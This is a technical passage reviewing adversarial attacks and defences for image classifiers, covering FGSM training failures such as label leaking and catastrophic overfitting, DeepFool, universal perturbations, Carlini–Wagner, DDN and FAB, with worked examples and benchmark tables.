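They call this label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, so the perturbation contains information about that label. For instance, in the logistic regression on 3s and 7s, the pattern alone reveals the digit. A network trained on such images could learn to recognise the pattern instead of the digit. By their definition, a label has leaked if the network classifies the altered image correctly when the attack used the correct label, but wrongly when it didn't.

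The effect disappeared when they trained and tested with steps towards the least likely class, where accuracy was 77.3% on unaltered images and 73.4% on altered ones. It also disappeared under iterated attacks, whose perturbations are presumably harder to predict. They recommend that testers use the network's predicted label instead of the correct one. They also found leaking in the MNIST network of Goodfellow and colleagues, but on only 79 of 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3, too few to have attracted attention.

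Leaked information may not fully explain the effect. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports higher accuracy on altered images than on clean ones even when the attack didn't use the correct label. It argues that single-step training can change the loss function so that, at small budgets, the FGSM step lowers the loss. Label leaking would then be an extreme case of gradient masking.

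### Two ways to satisfy the training objective

Tramèr and colleagues explain why single-step training tends to produce gradient masking. The training loss on FGSM examples can become small either because the network classifies every nearby image correctly or because the loss curves so sharply near the image that FGSM no longer finds damaging perturbations. The objective doesn't distinguish these solutions, since the network's parameters determine both its predicted labels and the attack.

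Their transfer results support the idea that training with single-step examples weakens the attack itself. Single-step examples made on ordinary networks of other designs fooled an ordinary Inception v3 42% to 44% of the time, compared with only 35% to 36% for those made on the two networks trained with single-step examples.

Training on examples with a random first step didn't solve the problem. An MNIST network trained this way classified over 90% of such examples correctly, but only 18.0% of images from a 20-step PGD attack. Tramèr and colleagues therefore took some of the training examples from other, fixed networks, whose gradients the training couldn't affect. On Inception v3, this reduced the highest error under transferred attacks from 40.8% to about 34%, but it didn't help against iterated attacks on the network itself.

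Whether gradient masking develops depends partly on the perturbation budget. Mądry and colleagues found that FGSM training gave no robustness to PGD at large budgets. At smaller budgets, the loss was often linear enough that FGSM and PGD found similar examples.

### Catastrophic overfitting

By 2020, PGD training was the standard defence, but it needed several gradients for every training step. "Free" adversarial training was faster because it used each backward pass to update both the perturbation and the network. *Fast is better than free* (2020) reports that it still took over 10 hours on CIFAR-10 and two days on ImageNet. In that paper, Wong, Rice and Kolter returned to FGSM. They started each perturbation at a random point within the budget, took one gradient step, and obtained robustness comparable to PGD training.

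They also identified a failure called catastrophic overfitting. Partway through training, accuracy under multi-step attacks suddenly collapses, while accuracy under FGSM stays high or rises. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) reports this collapse in FGSM training without a random start, using ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. In one run, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch (one pass through the training data). In three runs with different random seeds, the collapse came between epochs 19 and 21.

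Pan also saved the network every 100 batches. The table compares the last healthy copy with the next one. The cosine is between the directions of the training attack and ten-step PGD.

| Measurement | Before | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy under ten-step PGD | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine between the attack directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

Anyone watching only the training loss and ordinary accuracy would think the network was improving. A weak iterated attack gave the same false impression, because accuracy under three PGD steps of 2/255 rose to 86% while ten-step PGD was defeating the network.

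### Explanations for the collapse

Most explanations involve sharp curvature in the loss. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that the gap between the losses that FGSM and PGD reach becomes large during FGSM training but stays small throughout PGD training.

Teymourian and colleagues attribute the curvature to the lack of variety in FGSM examples, all of which lie at the same distance from their originals. They tested a collapsed network trained at 8/255 against other step sizes. It often failed at 2/255 but did well at 6/255. Kurakin and colleagues had noticed in 2016 that networks trained at one value of ε became robust only to that value, and recommended drawing ε at random for each image.

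Pan looks at the network's weights instead. Training programs often keep a moving average of the weights, which changes much more slowly than the weights do. Under ten-step PGD, this average kept an accuracy of 44% to 46% throughout the collapse. Pan then tested networks at intermediate points between the average and the collapsed weights. Across these points, the training loss varied by no more than 7.5%, while PGD accuracy fell by 69% to 77% of its starting value. This fits the two solutions that Tramèr and colleagues described, and it explains why training doesn't undo the collapse. It doesn't fully explain why the weights move towards masking. Pan treats the movement as random drift, but accepts that in plain FGSM training it has a persistent direction and eventually moves the average too.

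Other accounts describe what the network learns. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which a network learns to respond to a planted pattern. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that the network almost completely loses features shared by several classes. That loss could be a result of the collapse rather than its cause.

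### Preventing it

A random start delays or prevents the collapse in some settings but isn't dependable. *Towards Rapid and Robust Adversarial Training with One-Step Attacks* (2020) found that it worked only with certain step sizes and was sensitive to the network's architecture. Later methods add more noise, penalise curvature, or adapt the step size.

Teymourian and colleagues' method, SORA, adjusts the size of the attack step by comparing the gradients before and after it, both of which training computes anyway. Suppose the loss rises at a rate of 10 at the start of a step of 0.02 and at a rate of 6 at the end. If the rate keeps falling steadily, the loss will peak at 0.05, so a longer step would be better. If the rate had instead fallen to −10, the loss would peak at 0.01, so the step would be too long. SORA averages this comparison over recent batches to set a maximum step size, then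 draws a random step between zero and that maximum for each colour value. The angle between the two gradients can also serve as a warning, since in one run it began to widen about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged.

Pan remedies this by replacing the weights with their moving average whenever PGD accuracy on validation images drops more than 8 points below its best value. The underlying method also penalises differences between the scores for original and altered images. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, with results from Pan and the FastAT Benchmark. N-FGSM adds stronger noise, GradAlign penalises changes in the gradient within the budget, and NuAT and LIET are two of the strongest earlier single-step methods on CIFAR-10. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

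| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% |
| FGSM with random start | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 24.86% | 18.79% |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 14.41% | 10.20% |
| LIET | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% |
| Pan's method | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% |
| PGD | 44.33% | 21.44% | 17.04% |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% |

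The benchmark keeps the copy of each network that did best under PGD on validation images. That copy normally predates any collapse, so the FGSM row isn't close to zero. The best single-step methods now match multi-step training on these datasets. Pan's method took 1.05 hours per run, compared with about two hours for PGD training.

Their reliability is less certain. Pan's underlying method collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs without the reset and in none of four with it, but the reset was triggered in only one of those four. In that run, raising the threshold from 8 points to 10 delayed the reset by one epoch and left the final accuracy at 7.94%. Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are consistent with a true failure rate as high as 53%. The reset also can't rescue plain FGSM training. One network collapsed on test images while its validation accuracy under PGD stayed high.

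Methods that work on the usual datasets can also fail elsewhere. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, Teymourian and colleagues measured robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 1.90% for N-FGSM and 35.54% for SORA. They searched for better settings for the older methods, but found none that worked well on PathMNIST without greatly reducing performance on other datasets such as CIFAR-10.

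## DeepFool and the search for the smallest perturbation

FGSM and PGD work within a perturbation budget that the tester chooses. DeepFool needs no budget because it looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Szegedy and colleagues had used L-BFGS on the same minimum-norm problem, but it was too slow for large datasets. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) developed DeepFool, which takes only a few steps per image, mainly as a practical way to measure robustness.

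They define the robustness of a classifier at an input x as

Δ(x) = the smallest ‖r‖₂ for which the label at x + r differs from the label at x.

The length of the smallest perturbation that changes the label of an image x is the Euclidean distance from x to the decision boundary. To measure the robustness of the whole classifier, "DeepFool: a simple and accurate method to fool deep neural networks" divides each distance by the Euclidean length of the image and averages the results over the test images. An average of 0.01 means that a perturbation one hundredth as long as the image is typically enough to change the label.

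The definition compares the labels before and after the change, even if the first label was wrong. A misclassified image therefore counts as robust if it lies deep inside the wrong class's region. Wiyatno and colleagues point out that such an image needs no perturbation, and that moving it to the nearest boundary might even correct the mistake. Robust accuracy curves avoid this problem by assigning misclassified images a distance of zero.

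### Projection onto a flat boundary

For a two-class linear classifier with score f(x) = w·x + b, the boundary is a flat surface, and the shortest path to it runs at a right angle, parallel to w. Moving by −t·w changes the score by −t‖w‖₂². The score reaches zero when t = f(x) ÷ ‖w‖₂², so the smallest perturbation is

r = −(f(x) ÷ ‖w‖₂²)·w,

and its length is |f(x)| ÷ ‖w‖₂.

In the four-input classifier, w = (2, −1, 0.5, −0.5), ‖w‖₂² = 5.5 and the score is 0.4. The projection is therefore −0.0727 times w, with a length of 0.171. The table compares it with the sign step and a change to the first input alone, both of which reach the same boundary.

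| Perturbation | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign step: (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | 0.4 | 0.2 | **0.1** |
| Projection: (−0.145, 0.073, −0.036, 0.036) | 0.291 | **0.171** | 0.145 |
| First input only: (−0.2, 0, 0, 0) | **0.2** | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Each perturbation is the smallest possible in one norm (bold) and larger than necessary in the other two. The projection is about 15% shorter than the sign step, but its largest single change is about 45% bigger.

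### Repeating the projection for a curved boundary

The boundary of a deep network isn't flat, so DeepFool replaces the network with a linear approximation, projects onto the flat boundary of that approximation, and starts again from the new point:

1. Compute the score f and its gradient ∇f at the current point.
2. Move by −(f ÷ ‖∇f‖₂²)·∇f.
3. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise return to step 1.

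The perturbation is the sum of all the moves.

For example, a classifier with two inputs and the score f(x) = x₁² + 4x₂² − 4 has the ellipse x₁² + 4x₂² = 4 as its decision boundary, with the positive class outside. At the starting point (2, 1), the score is 4 and the gradient is (2x₁, 8x₂) = (4, 8), so DeepFool's first step is −(4 ÷ 80)·(4, 8) = (−0.2, −0.4).

| Moves made | Point | Score | Length of last move |
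|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1) | 4 | – |
| 1 | (1.8, 0.6) | 0.68 | 0.447 |
| 2 | (1.732, 0.509) | 0.038 | 0.113 |
| 3 | (1.727, 0.504) | 0.00013 | 0.007 |

DeepFool's total perturbation has a length of about 0.566. The nearest point on the ellipse is (1.665, 0.554), at a distance of 0.558, so the perturbation is about 1.5% too long. Following the first gradient in a straight line to the ellipse would give a length of 0.571. Recomputing the gradient removes some of that excess, but not all of it, because each step is the shortest from the current point rather than from the original image.

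The points in the table approach the ellipse but never cross it, because this score curves upwards and each step based on the linear approximation stops slightly short. A point exactly on the boundary, or just before it, doesn't fool the classifier, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the final perturbation by 1.02. After two moves in the example, this puts the point at (1.727, 0.4995), just inside the ellipse.

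With a single input variable, DeepFool's update is x − f(x) ÷ f′(x), which is Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. With many input variables there is still only one equation, so it has infinitely many solutions, and DeepFool moves to the nearest solution of the linearised equation. In optimisation, this is known as the normal flow method. It amounts to gradient descent with a step size set by the score and the length of the gradient.

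Choosing the step size this way avoids one of FGSM's failures. In the earlier one-input example, where a fixed step of 0.1 passed over the adversarial examples, the score starts at 0.4 and falls at a rate of 10. DeepFool therefore moves to 0.04, where the score is zero, and the extra 2% changes the label.

*SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) gives conditions under which the moves converge to the boundary. Suppose the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance and is never shorter than ζ near the image. After a move of length s, the remaining score is at most βs²/2, so the next move is no longer than βs²/(2ζ). Once the moves are short, each is far shorter than the last, as in the table. The proof also requires the image to be close enough to the boundary. Networks with rectifiers don't meet the smoothness condition, since their gradients jump wherever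 a rectifier switches on or off. Even where the result applies, it guarantees only that DeepFool reaches the boundary, not that it reaches the nearest point on it.

### Many classes and other norms

With more than two classes, the predicted class has a separate boundary with each of the others. In a linear classifier these boundaries are flat, and the region in which the predicted class leads is a polyhedron with at most one face for each other class. For class k, let gₖ be the predicted class's score minus the score of class k, and let vₖ be the gradient of class k's score minus the gradient of the predicted class's score. The distance to the boundary with class k is

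gₖ ÷ ‖vₖ‖₂,

and DeepFool projects onto the nearest boundary by moving (gₖ ÷ ‖vₖ‖₂²)·vₖ. No other boundary can block the way, because the path would have to cross it sooner, and it would then be the nearer of the two.

The nearest class is not always the one with the second-highest score. Melamed and colleagues later used essentially the same ratio to choose targets for a fixed-budget attack.

For a deep network, DeepFool builds a new polyhedron from the gradients at each step, so the nearest class can change between steps. It needs one gradient for each class it compares. On an ordinary ImageNet network with 1,000 classes, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues counted an average of 23 gradients per image, too few to cover every class even once. The program evidently compares only a few likely classes, which saves a lot of time but could miss a nearer boundary with an unlikely class.

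The same procedure works in other norms. DeepFool divides each gap by the dual norm of vₖ and picks the class with the smallest result. In ℓ∞, whose dual is ℓ1, the move is then

(gₖ ÷ ‖vₖ‖₁)·sign(vₖ).

This is a sign step whose size comes from the gap instead of a chosen budget. On the four-input classifier, ‖v‖₁ is 4 and the gap is 0.4, so the step equals the FGSM step with ε = 0.1. With many classes, the two attacks can differ even on a linear model, because FGSM doesn't aim at the boundary with a single class.

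### The original measurements

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with FGSM and L-BFGS on six networks, but they didn't run L-BFGS on ImageNet. The table gives the average Euclidean length of the perturbation relative to that of the image, and the time to attack one image. LeNet is a small convolutional network, and CaffeNet is a close relative of AlexNet.

| Network | DeepFool | FGSM | L-BFGS |
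|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 (110 ms) | 1.0 (20 ms) | 0.25 (over 4 s) |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11 (50 ms) | 0.39 (10 ms) | 0.12 (over 2 s) |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 (1,100 ms) | 0.12 (180 ms) | 0.024 (over 50 s) |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 (220 ms) | 0.13 (50 ms) | 0.039 (over 7 s) |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 (510 ms) | 0.035 (50 ms) | – |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 (800 ms) | 0.047 (80 ms) | – |

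DeepFool usually needed fewer than three iterations. On GoogLeNet, the L2 norm of its perturbations was about 1/500 of the image's norm and 1/25 of the norm of FGSM's perturbations. DeepFool took four to ten times as long as FGSM, but less than 1/30 as long as L-BFGS.

L-BFGS perturbations were 4% to 30% longer than DeepFool's. L-BFGS is a targeted attack, though, so some of the difference may come from the choice of target rather than the quality of the search.

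The small number of iterations also gives some support to the argument about linearity. If a network's scores curved sharply and unpredictably between an image and its nearest adversarial example, a linear approximation would seldom find the boundary within three iterations. Later measurements of the angle at which DeepFool reaches the boundary are less favourable to that argument.

### Was the comparison with FGSM fair?

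The choice of norm is one of two features of the test that make FGSM look worse. FGSM is the best single step under an ℓ∞ budget, but the test measured Euclidean length, and changing every pixel equally is inefficient by that measure. The gap between FGSM and DeepFool narrowed when Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used the ℓ∞ version of DeepFool and measured the largest change relative to the largest pixel value.

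| Network | DeepFool, ℓ∞ | FGSM, ℓ∞ | Ratio in ℓ∞ | Ratio in ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.10 | 0.26 | 2.6 | 5.0 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.04 | 0.11 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.008 | 0.024 | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 0.028 | 1.9 | 4.3 |

The two attacks also set the perturbation size differently. DeepFool finds a separate size for each image, but FGSM used one ε for the whole dataset, the smallest that made the network misclassify 90% of the images. Easy images therefore received perturbations large enough for the hard ones. Suppose four images have smallest perturbations of 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.12. Their average is 0.05, but a single ε that fools all four must be 0.12, which is 2.4 times as large, even if the attack always moves in the best direction. An effect of this size could account for most of the remaining gap in ℓ∞.

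*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) removed this handicap by searching for the smallest successful ε on each image, first doubling or halving ε and then narrowing the range. It scores an attack by how close its perturbations come to the smallest found by any of about a hundred attack implementations. A score of 100 means the attack matched the best result on every image. The table gives ℓ2 scores for five CIFAR-10 networks. The single-step attack here moves along the rescaled gradient, which suits ℓ2 better than the sign step.

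| Network | DeepFool | One gradient step |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.2 | 44.3 |
| Certified defence | 57.6 | 45.6 |
| Adversarial training with data augmentation | 50.0 | 36.0 |
| Adversarial training against unseen attacks | 27.1 | 25.6 |
| Defence that obscures gradients | 0.9 | 37.8 |
| Average | 40.6 | 37.9 |

DeepFool does better than the single-step attack on the first four networks, though only slightly on the fourth. It fails on the last because it takes both the direction and the length of each move from the gradient, so a misleading gradient makes both wrong. The single-step attack takes only the direction from the gradient and tries many lengths.

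In ℓ∞, FGSM scored 62.9 on average and DeepFool 46.8. On the network that obscures its gradients, DeepFool again scored only 0.9, while FGSM scored 51.8. On the network trained against unseen attacks, DeepFool scored 27.0 and FGSM 62.1. The original finding that DeepFool gives much smaller perturbations than FGSM therefore holds in ℓ2 for networks with useful gradients, but not generally in ℓ∞.

The search also removes most of FGSM's speed advantage. It uses 20 gradients per image, while the original DeepFool code uses about 24 on the ordinarily trained network.

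### Fine-tuning on adversarial examples

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tested whether smaller perturbations make better training data. They trained copies of the four MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks for five more epochs at half the learning rate. For each network, one copy trained only on DeepFool examples, another only on FGSM examples, and a third, as a control, on unaltered images.

Training on DeepFool examples increased the average distance to the decision boundary by about 50% for the MNIST networks and about 40% for Network in Network, with clear gains after a single epoch. Training on FGSM examples could reduce that distance, and it raised the error on unaltered test images in every case.

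| Network | Unaltered images | DeepFool examples | FGSM examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.0% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.7% | 1.5% | 4.9% |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 11.5% | 11.2% | 21.2% |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 22.6% | 20.0% | 28.6% |

The researchers attribute this result to overly large FGSM perturbations. On LeNet, the ε that fooled 90% of MNIST images gave perturbations with the same norm as the images. Changes that large can alter which digit an image shows, so the network learns from wrongly labelled images. To test this, the researchers trained networks on DeepFool perturbations multiplied by 2 and 3, and these networks were less robust than those trained on the original perturbations. They also show a handwritten 1 that begins to look like a 7 as the multiplier grows.

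This supports perturbation size as a cause, because the directions came from the same attack each time. It doesn't show that FGSM examples are bad training data in general. Goodfellow and colleagues had lowered test error on MNIST with FGSM examples, but they mixed in unaltered images and recomputed the adversarial examples as the network changed. The fine-tuning study mixed in no unaltered images and kept the same training data for all five epochs. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that the two set-ups differ significantly, but they didn't test how much each difference mattered.

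The robustness figures are also somewhat circular, because DeepFool both produced the training examples and measured the result. If the training had only made DeepFool worse at finding small perturbations, the network would still have looked more robust. The lower test errors don't have this weakness, because measuring them doesn't involve DeepFool.

### How far from the minimum DeepFool can be

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues state that DeepFool is greedy and may not find the smallest perturbation. The perturbation it finds changes the label, so its size is an upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary. They believe from experience that this bound is close to the true distance.

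Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues checked two properties that a smallest perturbation must have. One is that it ends on the boundary, so shrinking it at all should restore the original label. On a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, many DeepFool perturbations still changed the label when shortened to about 90% of their length. DeepFool stops at the first misclassified point it reaches, which may lie well past the boundary, and the extra 2% it adds to the perturbation explains little of the unnecessary length. Searching back along the line to the original image shortened the perturbations by 15% to 19% on four other CIFAR-10 networks.

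A smallest perturbation must also meet the boundary at a right angle, because otherwise moving its endpoint along the boundary would shorten it. The perturbation is then parallel to the gradient of the score difference at its endpoint, so the cosine of the angle between them is 1. In the ellipse example the cosine is 0.98. DeepFool's average was 0.89 on LeNet, 0.21 on a larger WideResNet and 0.14 on ResNet18. The last two correspond to angles of about 78° and 82°, so on those networks DeepFool's perturbations were far from parallel to the gradient at their endpoints. This agrees with Sotoudeh and Thakur's finding that gradients change greatly between an image and its adversarial example, even though a few linear steps are enough to change the label.

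Later attacks found much smaller perturbations. On the ordinarily trained WideResNet, DeepFool's perturbations had a median length of 0.26, compared with 0.09 for the best attack that Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tested.

DeepFool's overestimate varies between networks, which can distort comparisons between them. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained ResNet18 with and without max-pooling. Measured with DeepFool, the median distance to the boundary more than doubled with pooling, from 0.40 to 0.90. With five stronger attacks, the increase was between 21% and 56%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had made the same criticism of FGSM, which exaggerated the benefit of fine-tuning in one of their tests and missed an initial loss of robustness. Both cases are reasons to compare networks only with the strongest attack available.

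Another practical limit is that DeepFool is untargeted, since it always moves towards whichever class looks nearest. Fixing the class in advance gives a simple targeted version, but it has to keep moving until that class scores higher than every other class, not just the original one.

The basic algorithm also ignores the limits on pixel values. It may brighten a pixel that is already white, and clipping the result removes part of the perturbation and can restore the original label. On large images, rounding is a greater problem, as it is for a single ℓ2 step. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured a median perturbation length of 0.31 for DeepFool on a standard ImageNet ResNet-50. Spread evenly, that is about a fifth of a colour level per value, which rounding to whole levels would erase. Such a perturbation is therefore more useful as a measurement of the network than as an image that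 someone could save and send.

### One perturbation for many images

DeepFool computes a new perturbation for each image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, used it to build a single perturbation v that changes the labels of most images. The procedure starts with v = 0 and goes through a set of training images:

1. Add v to the image. If the label changes, go on to the next image.
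2. Otherwise, run DeepFool from the altered image to find the extra perturbation that changes its label.
3. Add this to v. If v now exceeds the size limit, replace it with the nearest perturbation within the limit.

The procedure passes through the set repeatedly until v changes the labels of a chosen share of the images.

The researchers used 10,000 ImageNet training images and limited v to either a Euclidean length of 2,000 or a largest change (ℓ∞ norm) of 10, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 255. Both limits are about 4% of the corresponding norm of an average image, and the changes are hard to see. The table gives the share of 50,000 new images whose predicted label changed. The last column gives this share when the ℓ∞ perturbation made for VGG-19 is applied to each network.

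| Network | Own perturbation, ℓ2 | Own perturbation, ℓ∞ | VGG-19's perturbation, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% | 57.2% |
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% | 64.0% |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% | 73.5% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% | 77.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% | 53.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% | 58.0% |

An attacker who has such a perturbation can add it to a new image without computing a gradient or having access to the network. Finding the perturbation requires few training images. For GoogLeNet, a perturbation computed from 500 images, one for every two classes, changed the labels of more than 30% of new images.

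In a two-class linear classifier, the smallest perturbation for every image is a multiple of w. To see how far this holds for a deep network, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed separate perturbations for many images on CaffeNet, scaled each to length 1, and analysed which directions they had in common. A small number of directions accounted for much of the variation. A random perturbation of length 2,000 built from the 100 most important directions changed the labels of 38% of new images, compared with 10% for a fully random perturbation of the same length. The boundaries near different images are therefore partly aligned.

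The universal perturbation did much better than the random mixture, at about 85%, because the procedure searches for an especially effective direction. It isn't unique, since going through the training images in a different order gave clearly different perturbations for GoogLeNet, with cosine similarities of at most 0.1. The networks also tended to assign the altered images to a few dominant classes, which the researchers suggest occupy large regions of the input space.

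Training on universal perturbations gave limited protection. The researchers fine-tuned VGG-F for five epochs, adding one of ten precomputed perturbations to about half of the training images. A new universal perturbation made for the fine-tuned network still changed 76.2% of labels, down from 93.7%. When they repeated the process with fresh perturbations, the figure rose to 80.0%.

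## Later minimum-norm attacks and how close they come to the minimum

Like DeepFool, later minimum-norm attacks give only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, so a weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is.

This error can reverse a comparison. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) reports attacks on two adversarially trained MNIST networks, one from Mądry and colleagues and one trained for the paper. The table gives each network's accuracy under perturbations of Euclidean length up to 1.5. The last row uses the smallest perturbation that any of the three attacks found for each image.

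| Attack | Network of Mądry and colleagues | Network of Rony and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 93.1% | 92.7% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 73.0% | 88.0% |
| DDN | 69.9% | 87.6% |
| Smallest of the three | 67.3% | 87.2% |

The first network looks slightly better than the second under DeepFool, but it scores 20 points lower under the combined attacks. Part of that gap arises because the first network was trained with ℓ∞ perturbations and the second with ℓ2 perturbations.

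### A penalty with a tuned weight

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, kept the penalty approach of the L-BFGS attack but changed its parts. For a target class t, their ℓ2 attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c × max(highest score of any other class − score of t, 0).

The second term is zero once t has the highest score. The weight c now multiplies the classification term, so a larger c favours a successful attack over a short perturbation.

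The L-BFGS attack used the cross-entropy loss in place of this second term. On MNIST, cross-entropy gave perturbations with an average length of 4.35, compared with 3.47 for the score difference. Its gradient grows during the search, from an average of about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image to about 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, so a weight large enough to start the search is far too large near the end, when the attack should be shortening the perturbation. The scores change more evenly, and the target's score was close to linear along the straight line from an image to its adversarial example, with a correlation above 0.9.

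Carlini and Wagner keep pixel values valid by replacing each one with (tanh(w) + 1)/2 and searching over w. Every w gives a value between 0 and 1, so ordinary optimisers work without clipping.

The attack uses 20 rounds of binary search, with up to 10,000 gradient steps each, to find the smallest constant c that still produces the target label. The resulting perturbation was within 5% of the best found for any c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

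The ℓ∞ version needs a different penalty because the ℓ∞ norm depends only on the largest entry of the perturbation. Reducing that entry lets another become the largest, and the search can alternate between reducing the two. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every entry above a threshold, which they lower by 10% whenever all entries fall below it.

Their attack also exposed a case of gradient masking. Defensive distillation is a training method that makes a network's scores roughly 100 times larger. The softmax probabilities then saturate, and their gradients become so small that the computer rounds them to zero. L-BFGS and DeepFool failed on such networks when they used these gradients. L-BFGS worked again when it used the score difference instead.

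### Separating direction from length

The best weight c varies widely between images. On MNIST, Rony and colleagues found values from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a 65,536-fold range. Their attack, Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), has no such weight. It uses the gradient only to choose a direction and sets the length separately. It starts with δ = 0 and a length ε of 1, then repeats these steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ, rescale it to length α and add it to δ.
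2. If the image before this step already had a wrong label, multiply ε by 1 − γ. Otherwise multiply it by 1 + γ.
3. Rescale δ to length exactly ε.
4. Clip the image to valid pixel values and round it to whole colour levels.

The attack returns the shortest successful perturbation it finds. The researchers set γ to 0.05 and gradually reduced α from 1 to 0.01.

On the four-input classifier, without clipping or rounding, the gradient always gives the right direction, so DDN only has to find the perturbation's length. The length rises to 1.05, then shrinks by 5% per step to 0.1744 after 36 steps. The next length, 0.1657, is too short. From then on, steps alternate between success and failure, and each pair reduces the length by 0.25%, since 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975. After 52 steps, DDN has a perturbation of length 0.1709, compared with the true minimum of 0.1706.

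The table compares the average ℓ2 length of the perturbations found by DDN with 1,000 steps and by two earlier attacks. The results come from two sets of tests on networks of the same design, and the averages cover only successful attacks.

| Images | Measured by | Carlini–Wagner | DeepFool | DDN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini and Wagner | 1.36 | 2.11 | – |
| MNIST | Rony and colleagues | 1.40 | 1.97 | 1.42 |
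| CIFAR-10 | Carlini and Wagner | 0.17 | 0.85 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | Rony and colleagues | 0.154 | 0.180 | 0.148 |
| ImageNet | Carlini and Wagner | 0.32 | 0.91 | – |
| ImageNet | Rony and colleagues | 0.469 | 0.380 | 0.362 |

DDN roughly matches the Carlini–Wagner attack and is much faster. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, 100 steps of DDN took under 10 minutes, while the Carlini–Wagner attack took over 35 hours.

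The two sets of tests disagree about DeepFool. On CIFAR-10, its perturbations were five times as long as Carlini–Wagner's in the first set but only 16% longer in the second. On ImageNet, they were longer in the first set and shorter in the second. The difference may come from the code, because Carlini and Wagner wrote their own version of DeepFool, while Rony and colleagues used one from a public library. In the second set, DeepFool also had a lower median perturbation length than DDN on ImageNet, 0.27 against 0.32, though DDN's figures include rounding to whole colour levels.

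### Correcting DeepFool's drift

Each DeepFool step takes the shortest route from the current point to the estimated decision boundary, but DeepFool has no mechanism for moving the search back towards the original image. Two later attacks add one.

SuperDeepFool, from Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, builds directly on the fact that a smallest ℓ2 perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle. It runs DeepFool until the label changes, computes the gradient w of the score difference at that point, and replaces the perturbation r with its component along w:

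r → ((r·w) ÷ ‖w‖₂²)·w.

It then runs DeepFool again from the new point and repeats the cycle. In the ellipse example, one correction followed by one more DeepFool step cuts the excess over the true minimum from 1.5% to 0.3%.

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, use the original image at every step. Their attack, FAB, works as follows:

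1. Linearise the scores at the current point xᵢ and choose the class with the nearest flat boundary, as DeepFool does.
2. Find the shortest move a from xᵢ to that boundary, and the shortest move b from the original image x to the same boundary. Both must respect the pixel limits.
3. Move to (1 − α)(xᵢ + ηa) + α(x + ηb) and clip the result. The factor η is at least 1 and helps to cross the boundary. The weight α is ‖a‖ ÷ (‖a‖ + ‖b‖), up to a fixed maximum.
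4. If the label is now wrong, save the point if it is the closest so far, then move 10% of the way back to x.
5. Return to step 1.

At the end, three forward passes narrow down where the line from x to the best adversarial example crosses the boundary.

In the ellipse example, DeepFool's first step leads to (1.8, 0.6). Projecting the original point (2, 1) onto the boundary linearised at (1.8, 0.6) gives (1.668, 0.557), very close to the true nearest point (1.665, 0.554). DeepFool instead moves to (1.732, 0.509). With α = 0.1 and η = 1, FAB moves to (1.726, 0.514), a tenth of the way from DeepFool's point to the better one. A small α is a cautious choice because the linear approximation is most reliable near the current point.

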